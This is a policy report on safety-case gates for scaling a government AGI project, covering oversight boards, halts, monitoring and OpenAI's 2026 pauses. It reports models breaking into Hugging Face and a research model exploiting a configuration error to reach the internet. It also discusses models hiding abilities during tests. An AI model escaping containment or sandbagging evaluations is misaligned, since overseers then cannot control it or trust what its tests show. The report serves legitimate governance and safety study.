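# Safety-case gates on scaling in a government AGI project

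## What a safety gate is and what a government AGI project would be

A safety gate is a fixed point in a technical program that work may not pass until a named authority approves. Governments have long required gates for nuclear plants, military aircraft and weapons programs, where a mistake can kill many people and cannot be undone. AI companies began to write gates into their policies in 2023, and some researchers now want any government that builds advanced AI to commit to gates too.

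Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. A government AGI project is a program to build it that a government owns or directs. Under the proposal, such a project could not scale until a written argument that the next step is safe had passed review and an official had signed it. Engineers in older industries call this argument a safety case. Scaling means either training a model with substantially more computation or giving an existing model more access, permissions or users.

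### How far a government AGI project exists

No state AGI project is publicly known as of late November 2026. The United States has an official recommendation to start one, and readers of headlines could easily mistake two federal efforts for such a project.

The recommendation came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its *2024 Report to Congress*. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to report on what trade with China means for national security. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, and its first key recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second standard is higher than the first, so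 the managers of a program built on that wording would not know which one Congress had funded them to meet. The recommendation contains no safety condition, but it names two measures in particular: multiyear contracting authority, so that agencies could commit money to AI, cloud and data-center companies for years ahead, and a "DX" rating, the top level in the system by which the Pentagon moves its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

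It also doesn't specify who would build the AGI. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had left the design to the executive branch. Under that plan, contractors would hold the models and most of the evidence about them, while the government would control funding and approval.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) responded to the commission by proposing the Apollo program as an alternative model. By their figures, each program took about 0.4 percent of US economic output a year, or about $100 billion in today's terms. The Manhattan Project was secret, military and aimed at a single device, while Apollo was public, civilian and useful in many fields. Chessen and Martell prefer Apollo mainly because they expect secrecy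 to reduce public trust and think a country gains more from spreading AI through its economy than from inventing it first. Their proposal would fund safety research and rigorous testing, but it includes no point at which work must stop for approval. The choice of model still matters for gates because an Apollo-style agency could publish a safety case for outsiders to challenge, while a Manhattan-style agency could show it only to people with the right clearance.

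The Genesis Mission is the federal effort that most resembles a national AI project in scale. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an executive order of November 24, 2025, compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project and puts the Energy Department in charge. The department must build a shared platform that combines federal supercomputers, scientific datasets, AI agents and AI models for particular sciences. According to the Department of Energy (2025), the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The order does not mention AGI or include a safety gate. It requires cybersecurity, vetting of users and a yearly report on such matters as the platform's status, users and scientific results, but it does not require anyone to approve a larger training run.

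A year on, Genesis looks like a research portfolio. Its director, Darío Gil, counted 297 projects chosen from more than 5,000 proposals, and the teams usually keep their inventions while the government gets the right to use them, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in contributions such as computing and model access, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Both chambers of Congress turned down a $1.2 billion budget request for the department's AI and quantum office. These sums are small compared with Chessen and Martell's $100 billion a year.

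Neither the Super Intelligence Force nor the Justice Department's related task force builds AI models or approves training runs. Trump announced the force on October 4, 2026, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, at its head. It coordinates policy among agencies and does no AI research of its own, according to the Financial Express. The "Super Intelligence" in its name refers to AI in general. Five days before the announcement, Trump had ordered federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", and under the order, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, it covers the same technologies as the old one. The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, so its report is due around the start of February 2027. The Justice Department task force, the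 newer of the two, was made public on November 5. It will serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group and coordinate the department's AI cases, as the National Law Review describes in *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The federal checks on new models that exist alongside these efforts are voluntary and apply to private companies. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier models, according to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*. Companies also agreed to work with "independent auditors" in a September 2026 White House accord, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

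### The parts of a gate

Every gate has a trigger, a body of required evidence, a reviewer and a sign-off authority.

The trigger is what activates the gate. It can be a date, a request to start a training run, an amount of computation, or a capability threshold, which is a level of ability in a model that, once reached, triggers a gate or stricter safeguards. Engineers can estimate how much computation a training run will use, so a trigger based on computation can activate the gate before the run begins. But they can measure an ability only once a model is at least partly trained, so a capability threshold works only if somebody tests the model often enough.

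The required evidence is what the builders must hand over, and the reviewer is whoever checks it. The sign-off authority is the person or body that approves opening the gate and answers for that decision afterwards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual process: the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board of directors or a regulator receives the result. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. The paper also counts government organizations as possible developers "in theory", though today's developers are private companies. When a company submits a safety case to a regulator, the regulator has different interests from the company. In a state project, one department could write the case, review it and sign it, so the gate could have all four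 parts on paper without any independent check.

Gates also differ in what they hold back. A gate on training applies before the new model exists, so the evidence has to consist of forecasts: tests of the previous model, trends from smaller training runs, and plans for what the staff will do if abilities jump. These forecasts become weaker as the step up in computation gets larger. A gate on internal deployment applies to a finished or half-finished model that only the organization itself will use. Testers can examine this model directly, and the decision depends on which networks it may reach, what it may do there without approval, and who could steal it. A gate on release comes last, before outsiders get access, when the main worry becomes what they might do with the model.

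A government might never release its most capable model, although public debate focuses on release. It could instead restrict the model to the armed forces or intelligence services permanently. A gate on release would then never apply, so any protection would have to come from the gates on training and internal deployment.

### A safety case for a single claim

By Buhl and colleagues' definition, a safety case lays out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to operate under particular conditions. It consists of a main claim (which they call an objective), an argument for that claim, evidence for each step of the argument, and a statement of scope, which sets the conditions under which the safety case holds. The writer has to explain why the evidence shows that the system is safe enough, so a folder of test results or a checklist of good practice does not qualify.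 Industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics objected that builders who only followed design rules had little reason to think about how their own system might fail.

Suppose the claim is that a certain model cannot break into a computer network and reach a chosen target without human help. The scope names one version of the model, a fixed set of tools, a computing budget per attempt and ordinary company networks as the targets. The argument needs five premises, and specialists call it an inability argument because it concludes that the model could not do the harm even if it tried.

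1. An intruder has to complete a chain of steps: find a way in, gain higher privileges, move to other machines, reach the target. Records of past intrusions support this, along with the judgment of experts.
2. The model fails somewhere along the chain whenever testers let it try. Repeated runs on practice networks support this.
3. The practice networks are no harder to enter than real ones. Human testers can attack both kinds and compare how long each takes.
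4. Better instructions and tools would not carry the model through. Testers can retrain the model on hacking tasks, give it the best software they have, and repeat the runs.
5. Where the model fails under test, it would also fail outside the test. No test supports this premise.

The fifth premise is hard to test because it concerns what the model does when nobody is testing it. A model that recognizes a practice network might hold back, and more tests on practice networks cannot settle the question because it might hold back in those too. Testers can look for indirect signs. If scores rise sharply after a little retraining, for instance, the model could probably do more than it had shown. Even then, a reviewer has to judge whether a model that did not do something in tests is unable to do it.

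Even the second premise is weaker than it looks. If the model fails in all of 100 independent runs, the testers can say with 95 percent confidence only that its true success rate is below about 3 percent. (The bound is the rate *p* at which 100 straight failures would have a 5 percent chance, so (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05. For larger numbers of runs, it is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.) If the true rate were at that bound, a model that never succeeded in testing would still have a 95 percent chance of getting in at least once over its next 100 attempts.

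The fourth premise also becomes less reliable over time, because outsiders keep inventing better tools. In their own sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for this with a margin that includes a year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software. Once progress has used up the margin, the developer must write a new case. Their top-level objective is also numerical, and treats risk as unacceptable if the chance of an event with at least 1,000 deaths reaches one in ten million a year. Runs on practice networks can't come close to showing such a low probability directly, so the case depends almost entirely on argument.

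Nobody could honestly make the intrusion claim for the strongest models of 2026. In July, OpenAI's autonomous systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (AFP, *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force*, Khaleej Times, 2026). Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to argue that safeguards will contain it or that the model will not use it. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance for such systems. They also report that critics think safety cases create false confidence, while most practitioners consider them effective, and that there is little empirical evidence either way.

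### Proof of safety or proof of danger

In Buhl and colleagues' account of safety cases, a system counts as unsafe until somebody makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A gate that works this way holds the program until there is proof of safety, whereas the opposite arrangement lets the program run until there is proof of danger. The two lead to different decisions only when the evidence is unclear, as it often is with new AI models.

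The intrusion tests can show by how much. Suppose officials will tolerate a success rate of up to 1 percent, and both rules require 95 percent confidence before anything counts as proven.

| Test result | Gate that needs proof of safety | Rule that stops on proof of danger |
|---|---|---|
| No intrusions in 300 runs | Opens | Work continues |
| No intrusions in 100 runs | Stays shut | Work continues |
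| 3 intrusions in 100 runs | Stays shut | Work continues |
| 4 intrusions in 100 runs | Stays shut | Work stops |
| No runs at all | Stays shut | Work continues |

Three break-ins in 100 tries is three times the tolerated rate, but bad luck could still explain it at that level of confidence, so the program continues under the second rule. Officials could tighten the rule to halt work at the first successful break-in, but that would not help with the last row, because a program that never tests never has to stop under a rule that requires proof of danger. The people best able to find the danger therefore have a reason not to look. If the gate requires proof of safety instead, they have to test in order to continue.

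The case against the gate is that it may never open. If no method exists for showing that a highly capable model is safe, a demand for proof amounts to a ban, and the people making it should say so. Delay can also be dangerous, as Clayton implied when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". And a standard nobody can meet pressures officials to grant waivers, which are formal permission to pass a gate without meeting one of its requirements. These objections are serious, but in a secret program the alternative of scaling until someone proves danger looks even weaker, because outsiders who might have proved it cannot get access to the model or the test results.

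### Four questions to put to any gate

A well-written rule can still fail in practice, and a description of its four parts will not show whether it has. Finding out requires answering the following questions from the record of an actual gate.

1. Who set the threshold? A program that chooses its own can put it where no model will reach it for years, or word it so loosely that nobody can tell when one has.
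2. Who held the evidence, and who checked it? Reviewers who see only what the builders choose to show them are checking the builders' summary.
3. Who signed? It matters whether that person could have refused, whether a refusal would have hurt their career, and whether anybody held them to account when the approval turned out to be wrong.
4. How did people keep the gate, or hollow it out? Officials seldom abolish one openly. They can grant waivers until the exception becomes the routine, lower the threshold for evidence as a deadline nears, or reset the baseline, the reference point from which they measure growth in cost, computation or capability, so that a large step counts as a small one.

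## Proposals to put gates into a government AGI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) contains the most detailed public plan for gates inside a state AGI project. Hastings-Woodhouse interviewed experts in AI safety and governance, then recommended what the US government should do if it ever took direct control of AGI development. She takes no position on whether it should take control or how likely that is. Most other plans for a government or allied project leave the gates vague, and one writer doubts that formal review could keep up with events.

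### Four checkpoints for each model

Hastings-Woodhouse would have the project stop at several points in the life of a single model. At each one the technical teams present a safety case to a board, and they may go on only if a supermajority of the board votes yes. She suggests four checkpoints:

1. Before pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The staff have a finished plan for the run at this point, but no model.
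2. After pre-training and before post-training, the later stage in which developers tune the model for particular kinds of work and add safety features.
3. Before internal deployment, when the project's own staff want to start using the model for research or anything else. The board can allow some uses and refuse others.
4. At each expansion of permissions, before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

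None of these gates covers release to outsiders, which suits a project that might keep its best models secret permanently. The checkpoint after pre-training is reviewers' first chance to examine the model itself rather than forecasts. But it is a poor time to measure abilities, because a model without post-training follows instructions badly and may look weaker than it will be a month later.

The project cannot pass any checkpoint without a safety case, even if nobody yet knows how to make one. The board decides how much risk is acceptable, and it can set different limits for different harms. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that it might tolerate less risk of an irreversible loss of control over a model than of power becoming concentrated in a few hands. As an example of a numerical limit, she cites American nuclear regulation, which requires reactor designers to show that they expect a large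 core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. But reactor designers can add up failure rates for pumps and valves that have run for decades. AI developers have no comparable record, so they would find such a number much harder to defend.

Each safety case would also include an emergency plan for dangers that appear once staff are using the model. Commercial nuclear plants need a similar plan to get a license.

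### A board that can refuse

The board would get its authority from an act of Congress. Its main powers would be to decide whether the project can train a large model at a new level of computation and whether it can use an internally deployed model for particular kinds of research. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the board to concentrate on the project's largest model, because the many small runs researchers use for testing and debugging carry less risk.

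Few of the bodies she compares it with have had that much power. The Manhattan Project's Interim Committee, set up in 1945, could only advise the president, and the four physicists who advised the committee were not members. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons plants, can demand access and require the Energy Department to reply to its recommendations, but the department may reject them. The closest match is the five-member commission that heads the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose rules on reactor safety are binding.

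Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board, because AGI's uses and dangers extend well beyond the military, and she wants technical experts as full voting members. Finding them would be hard because the field has no agreed credential for judging catastrophic risk. She warns against treating a strong record in machine learning research as one. In a survey of 111 AI experts that she cites, most had never heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and familiarity with them strongly predicted how the experts saw the risk. She would rather recruit from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and from people who test defense technology.

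The survey also points to a difficulty with her rule. If people who know more about catastrophic risk are also more concerned about it, a rule that selects for the knowledge will tend to select for the concern, and the project's managers will complain that the board is stacked. Unless Congress had defined the expertise it wanted, a president who wanted to move quickly could instead nominate well-published researchers who have never thought much about catastrophic risk.

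Board members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as contractors who work on site. A secret project would probably use compartmentalization, which restricts information about each part of a program to people approved for that part, so a clearance alone isn't enough. A contractor might therefore see only one part. A board that has to judge a whole model would need access to every part, and Congress would have to write that into the act.

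The board would have authority only over technical safety. It could halt a training run, for example, but other parts of the government would decide whether and how to negotiate with a rival state afterwards. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board's authority partly to keep it from becoming too powerful. She admits that safety and geopolitics are hard to separate, since members who fear that a rival is catching up may accept more risk without noticing. As a partial remedy, she proposes a separate intelligence division that tracks other countries' progress and has no role in building AGI, which removes one motive for exaggerating how close a rival is. Several Manhattan Project scientists came to believe that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work on the bomb less cautious.

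Two more teams would check the builders' work from inside the project. One, an audit team, would make sure staff follow the safety rules and look for weaknesses in the safety methods. Ordinary federal auditors probably lack the technical knowledge for this, so Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general, an office the government sets up to watch a single program, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

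At every checkpoint, a risk-monitoring team would estimate how likely each kind of disaster would be if the project continued, and forecast the risk several steps ahead. Its members would not decide whether to proceed. In 1983 the National Research Council advised the federal government to keep the assessment of risks distinct from decisions about them, but it feared that separate staffs would communicate less, so it did not recommend them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants separate staffs anyway, because the stakes are high and geopolitical pressure could distort the estimates.

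The board could then compare the builders' safety case with these estimates. How useful that is depends on how good the estimates are, and she concedes that nobody has an established method for forecasting AI disasters. She suggests that the project's own models might help with the forecasts if the board agrees. But a model that was hiding its abilities would then help judge how dangerous it was, so the board would do well to refuse, at least for a model's forecasts about itself and its successors.

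### How empty seats change a vote

Hastings-Woodhouse does not specify the size of the board or the fraction that counts as a supermajority. If the board had five seats, like both of the nuclear bodies, and opening a gate took two thirds of the votes, four members would have to agree. If some seats were empty, the number of votes needed would depend on whether the law counts all the seats or only the members in office.

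| Members in office | Votes needed if the law counts members in office | Votes needed if the law counts all five seats |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4, so the gate cannot open |
| 2 | 2 | 4, so the gate cannot open |

If the law bases the required vote on the number of members in office, two people can approve a run that Congress meant to require four votes. When two members of a full board of five have doubts about a run, the president can wait for their terms to end and leave their seats empty instead of persuading either of them. Any two of the remaining three members can then approve the run.

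Vacancies would also weaken the balance between parties. The law on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Hastings-Woodhouse suggests as a model for appointments, allows no more than three of the board's five members to come from one party. On a full board, any four members voting together would include at least one from outside the largest party, but if only three members remained, all three could belong to the same party.

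Counting all five seats avoids both problems, but two vacancies would shut the project down regardless of the safety case. A shutdown would fit the principle that work stops until somebody shows it is safe, and it would also give the project's supporters a good reason to ask for a waiver. Congress could reduce this problem by letting members stay on until their successors take office.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let a simple majority of the board make lower-risk, reversible decisions, such as approving new evaluation techniques and changing the reporting requirements. On a five-member board, three members could therefore change how the teams test models and what they have to report, even though three votes are not enough to open a gate. Those changes would alter the evidence the board has at its next vote.

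### Reports, dissent and short halts

Between checkpoints, the board would depend on reports from the technical teams. Hastings-Woodhouse would require a report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and another whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. Growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms, would also trigger reports. By her account, OpenAI's policy at the time was to run new tests every time effective compute doubled, while Anthropic used a factor of four and Google DeepMind a factor of six. If effective compute grows tenfold, a team that reports at every doubling will file three reports, while a team that uses a factor of four or six will file one.

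Hastings-Woodhouse asks for a significant buffer between the threshold at which teams must report an ability and the higher one at which work must stop. For instance, if the project would pause for a model that can break into a network and reach its target unaided, teams might have to report a model that can complete half the steps. The buffer only works if tests are frequent enough that a model can't cross both thresholds between one test and the next.

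Reports would go to the board, to named officials in the executive branch, and to the audit and risk-monitoring teams. For emergencies, she would adapt CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to get urgent intelligence to the president. According to a declassified CIA account she cites, CRITIC cut the time such messages took from nine and a half hours to less than one hour within a year.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a dissent channel for staff who think their managers are making a mistake. The process would have to settle the disagreement, whereas channels at some federal agencies do little more than let leaders know that somebody disagrees. Her model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions, in which a three-person panel reviews the complaint, ideally with members who know the subject and are outside the complainant's chain of command. In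 the AGI project, the panel could come from the audit team. A surrogate could speak for the dissenter, who would stay anonymous and could appeal.

People who use dissent channels have weak legal protection. The US Office of Special Counsel says it is "untested" whether whistleblower law covers these channels. Contractors are protected when they report "a substantial and specific danger", but that phrase fits an existing hazard, such as a cracked pipe, better than a forecast about a future model. She proposes that Congress consider explicitly covering dissent channels and protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

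Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could also stop a training run by going to a single contact person, who would carry out the halt. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from higher up. The person who called the halt might have to send a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams within an hour, and a credible threat would reach the board and a senior official a few hours later. The board would decide if nobody resolved the matter at a lower level. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact person, because Hastings-Woodhouse proposes cutting the data centers off from outside networks, which rules out a remote off switch.

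Toyota runs its factories on a similar principle. Anyone on the line can pull a cord to stop production if they suspect a problem with quality or safety.

A spy, or an employee who wants the project to fail, could use the power to halt a run for sabotage. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an alternative in which staff could only request a halt, and the compliance or risk team would have to review the request quickly. But the review might come too late if a model got out of control fast. Some researchers think an AI that improves itself could become far more capable than people within hours or minutes, and she does not think the project could easily rule that out in advance. Her most cautious option is therefore to let staff halt a run at once and accept some risk of sabotage. Requiring senior approval after an hour should limit that risk.

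The harm from abuse looks small next to the danger Hastings-Woodhouse has in mind. A saboteur who stopped a run for an hour every day would use up about 4 percent of its time, and would have to identify himself to the contact person each time. Several people acting together could do more, and she sets no limit on repeated halts. A saboteur could do the most damage with a false alarm convincing enough to reach the board. She lists resuming training after a pause among the decisions that might need a supermajority, in which case two hesitant members of a five-member board could keep the run stopped.

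### Whether strict gates would lead to pauses

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the project should never proceed without a safety case. Because it may be impossible to produce "watertight" safety cases for very advanced models by the time the project can train them, she writes that "pauses are likely to be necessary". Many supporters of a government project would not like this conclusion.

As stated, the argument shows only that pauses may be necessary, because its premise is only that safety cases may be impossible in time. Showing that pauses are likely to be necessary would take evidence that safety science will lag behind. There is some evidence that it will. The break-in at Hugging Face has already ruled out the easiest kind of safety case for hacking, which is that the model is unable to do it, and the harder kinds are immature.

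"Watertight" is also a stricter standard than the one she uses elsewhere, which is a risk below a limit that the board sets. A team that only has to show less than a 1 percent chance of disaster will finish its safety case sooner than one that has to show less than one in a million. How often the project pauses therefore depends on the limit, which nobody has chosen yet. People who wanted to avoid pauses would push for a looser limit, since relaxing it attracts less notice than overruling the board.

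A refusal at a gate need not stop all of the project's work. The board could approve a model for one kind of research but not others, or the project could propose a smaller training run. Suppose the computers for the next run will be ready in nine months but the safety case will take fifteen, so the project has to wait six months. If a run half the size needs a safety case that takes ten months, the wait falls to one month. Smaller steps mean more votes and paperwork, but each safety case can rely more on evidence from the previous model.

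The gap could widen quickly once AI systems do much of the research. In Hastings-Woodhouse's example, automation makes AI development 30 times faster, which could require 30 times as many hours of human review. She proposes a hard limit on how much the project's own models may speed up its work. Without one, models would become ready for the next checkpoint far faster than people could judge whether they should pass it. AI might speed up the safety research too, but the project would have to trust the models that did it.

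The conclusion holds if the project keeps to its own rule while it builds much stronger models, but it is harder to believe that it would. She argues that a government has an advantage here, because a single project can set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful company will overtake it. But the project would then be racing another country, and she accepts that fear of a rival could tempt it to tolerate some risk of catastrophe. She would prepare for a long pause by planning to tell China about it, offer China verifiable evidence of the dangerous abilities, and open talks on a treaty.

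### What other blueprints require before scaling

Her gates are unusual compared with four other blueprints. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is a research note with a draft treaty, which its author calls work in progress. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States build frontier AI together with its allies and private companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) lays out a plan for a secure national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Harris and Harris wrote the report for the firm Gladstone AI after interviewing more than 100 specialists. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted such a project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*.

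| Blueprint | Needed before the project trains a larger model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A safety case | A technical board, by supermajority |
| Forethought | Whatever a future scaling policy requires | Member states, by weighted vote |
| Belfield | A pilot project "deemed successful" | Mainly the US government |
| Harris and Harris | Sign-off, with no set evidence | Leaders for strategy, security and control |
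| Situational Awareness | Nothing fixed | A chain of command yet to be designed |

Forethought models its proposed project on Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that the chip industry depends on. Members would vote in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. It could therefore make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), would need two thirds of the votes. Starting a training run is not listed as a major decision. Under the treaty, however, development would follow a "responsible scaling policy", a document that ties further scaling to safeguards, and adopting it would also need two thirds of the votes.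 Forethought does not specify what the policy would contain, so it could include a strict gate on training or none.

The rule for training models outside the project would be firmer than the one for the project itself. A member country would need approval from the project to train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ calculations, and inspectors would check that the model was not learning to automate AI research.

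The effect of the treaty's two-thirds rule depends on whether nonvoting shares count toward the total, a problem much like the one with empty seats on a board. Outside investors may buy up to 23 percent of the shares, and companies that buy them get no votes. If all shares count, the United States, with 52 percent, needs nearly 15 more percentage points, about what the other eight founders hold together. If companies buy the full 23 percent and only voting shares count, the United States holds 52 of 77, or 67.5 percent, and reaches two thirds by itself. Forethought's summary of the plan includes a further requirement that two thirds of the founding members agree, which would prevent this, but the draft treaty omits it.

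Forethought wants the project to be able to stop. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches in the data centers, chiefly in case the United States tried to take the project over. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, to get far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. The author would accept an earlier AGI in return for "the ability to stop and start", but does not discuss how much a tenfold jump would weaken the forecasts in the safety case.

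Belfield's partnership would grow in phases. The partners would agree on a pilot, buy the next generation of chips and train one frontier model, with risk assessments and tests before, during and after the run. If the pilot succeeded, they would buy better chips and train a larger model. This condition is weaker than a safety-case gate because the pilot's main purpose is to show that the partnership can work and to produce a frontier model. The pilot could do both even if the tests found serious problems, and Belfield does not say what test result would block the next phase. He expects the US government to make the decisions in consultation with allies and companies, which could always leave the partnership.

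He proposes stricter rules for private companies. Earlier in the paper, he suggests that a company might have to submit a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, and that regulators could eventually have to approve the run in advance. In his view, the run should not happen unless regulators are confident that the risks are low enough. For the partnership, he presents risk assessment as best practice and suggests that an international agency could oversee the project.

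The difference follows from his view that companies cut corners because they compete, whereas an allied project with a clear lead could take its time. He also argues that the project would have to discuss its evidence with partners who could leave, which would make a reckless decision by one leader less likely. Both points are reasonable, but the first depends on the lead lasting, and the second depends on allies being willing to leave and give up their share of the benefits. A rule requiring a safety case would still apply if the project lost its lead.

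Harris and Harris come closer to proposing a gate on training. They would probably want separate leaders for strategy, security, and AI control to approve any run that could produce a model with serious uses as a weapon, through a "balanced and fast" process. They also describe a full-time official for AI control who would have deep technical knowledge and some authority over development and deployment across the project, and who would report directly to its leadership. They say the project must be able to halt after a serious security breach, if there is evidence that control would be too difficult, or if oversight is close to failing.

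Harris and Harris don't require a safety case or set thresholds for training, and they leave open how many people must approve a decision and which decisions count as major. Those details could determine whether a training run goes ahead. The leader responsible for control can block a run if all three leaders must sign, but if two signatures are enough, the leaders for strategy and security can start it over that person's objection. Harris and Harris leave room for speed because they believe the race with China has already begun, and they accept that "checks and balances take time to develop and they slow down progress".

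They are stricter than Hastings-Woodhouse about how the overseers get information. They heard from dozens of people that some AI companies use their policy teams to filter what the government learns, so they want the overseers to talk to researchers "directly and constantly". A board that meets only to read safety cases would miss much of what researchers could tell it.

### The case for building without formal gates

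Aschenbrenner's description of a government AGI project includes no gates. He was mainly predicting the project rather than designing it, and he expected it by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the defense establishment. But he does explain why he would not rely on formal rules.

His argument depends on the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation quickly builds a stronger one. He writes that regulation might suit a world where AI develops slowly, but he fears that it "simply won't be up to" an intelligence explosion. He compares managing one to fighting a war. The situation would change every week, the data would be ambiguous, and officials would not know the problems in advance, let alone the solutions. In his main example, safety measurements on the latest model are unclear and the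 next training run might go wrong, so the project considers a three-month delay. It then receives intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead.

He thinks the country needs a serious chain of command at such a moment. He trusts the habits and institutions that have kept the American military under democratic control for centuries more than anything AI companies have invented. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He also wants the West to be far enough ahead to "spend some of our lead" on safety. He doesn't specify other checks and balances, and he says he isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

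His point about speed is a strong objection to a design like Hastings-Woodhouse's. If each of her four reviews took three weeks, they would add twelve weeks per model, which a project that trains one model a year could absorb. But if AI researchers could produce a new generation every three months, the reviews would take almost as long as the development and nearly halve the pace. Reviewers could save some of that time by working alongside the builders, so that most of the evidence was ready when training ended, but the project would still face some delay that a rival without gates would avoid.

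Aschenbrenner's point about surprises is weaker, because it counts more against thresholds written years ahead than against the requirement for approval. If nobody can foresee the dangers, a fixed list of forbidden abilities will miss some of them. But if the board must be convinced that the next run is safe, it can refuse for a reason nobody had thought of when Congress passed the act.

The stolen model is the hardest part of his example for a formal gate to handle. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge only whether the next run was safe, so it might refuse the run just when refusal carried the greatest strategic risk. Harris and Harris would have the strategic and safety questions considered together, which allows a trade-off but also means a frightening intelligence report could outweigh poor test results. The choice between them depends on whether the country seems more likely to stop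 when it should have gone on or to go on because of an exaggerated threat.

In Aschenbrenner's own scenario, somebody has to choose between a three-month delay and the next training run, which is the kind of decision a gate is meant to control. Without a gate, officials would make that choice on the day the intelligence arrived, with no agreed standard for how confident they must be that the model is safe. They would also have to decide when to start using up their lead, and the closer a rival seemed, the harder it would be to give up any of it.

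## OpenAI's proposal to require safety cases before training continues

OpenAI faced this kind of choice twice between July and September 2026, and both times it stopped some of its training. On September 28 it proposed a standing rule for such choices in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, which is part of post-training, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Ideally the documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

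The requirement would apply at about the same point as Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoint between pre-training and post-training, but company executives would conduct the review instead of a board created by Congress. It also covers less than her plan, because the guidelines deal only with reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

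### The incidents behind the proposal

After OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused the models in its research clusters that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job what could restart. By August 7 it had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have critical cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned run was still on hold while staff used smaller runs to check the safeguards and gather evidence about how the model would behave. The company acknowledged that it had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had missed some training runs in which models used tools.

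In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report on the company's new shutdown system. OpenAI again paused training of its strongest models and resumed on October 1 with the models cut off from the internet. The isolation it had been tightening since July had failed, but a second model monitoring the one in training caught the escape. A safety case written in August that relied on containment alone would have been wrong.

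Both incidents began inside OpenAI's research systems, so a gate on release would have come too late to prevent either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied to released models, and to internal ones only when they might get around oversight. The September proposal would require a safety case earlier, before training continues.

### What the documents must cover

Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that a safety case for a training run would have to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring.

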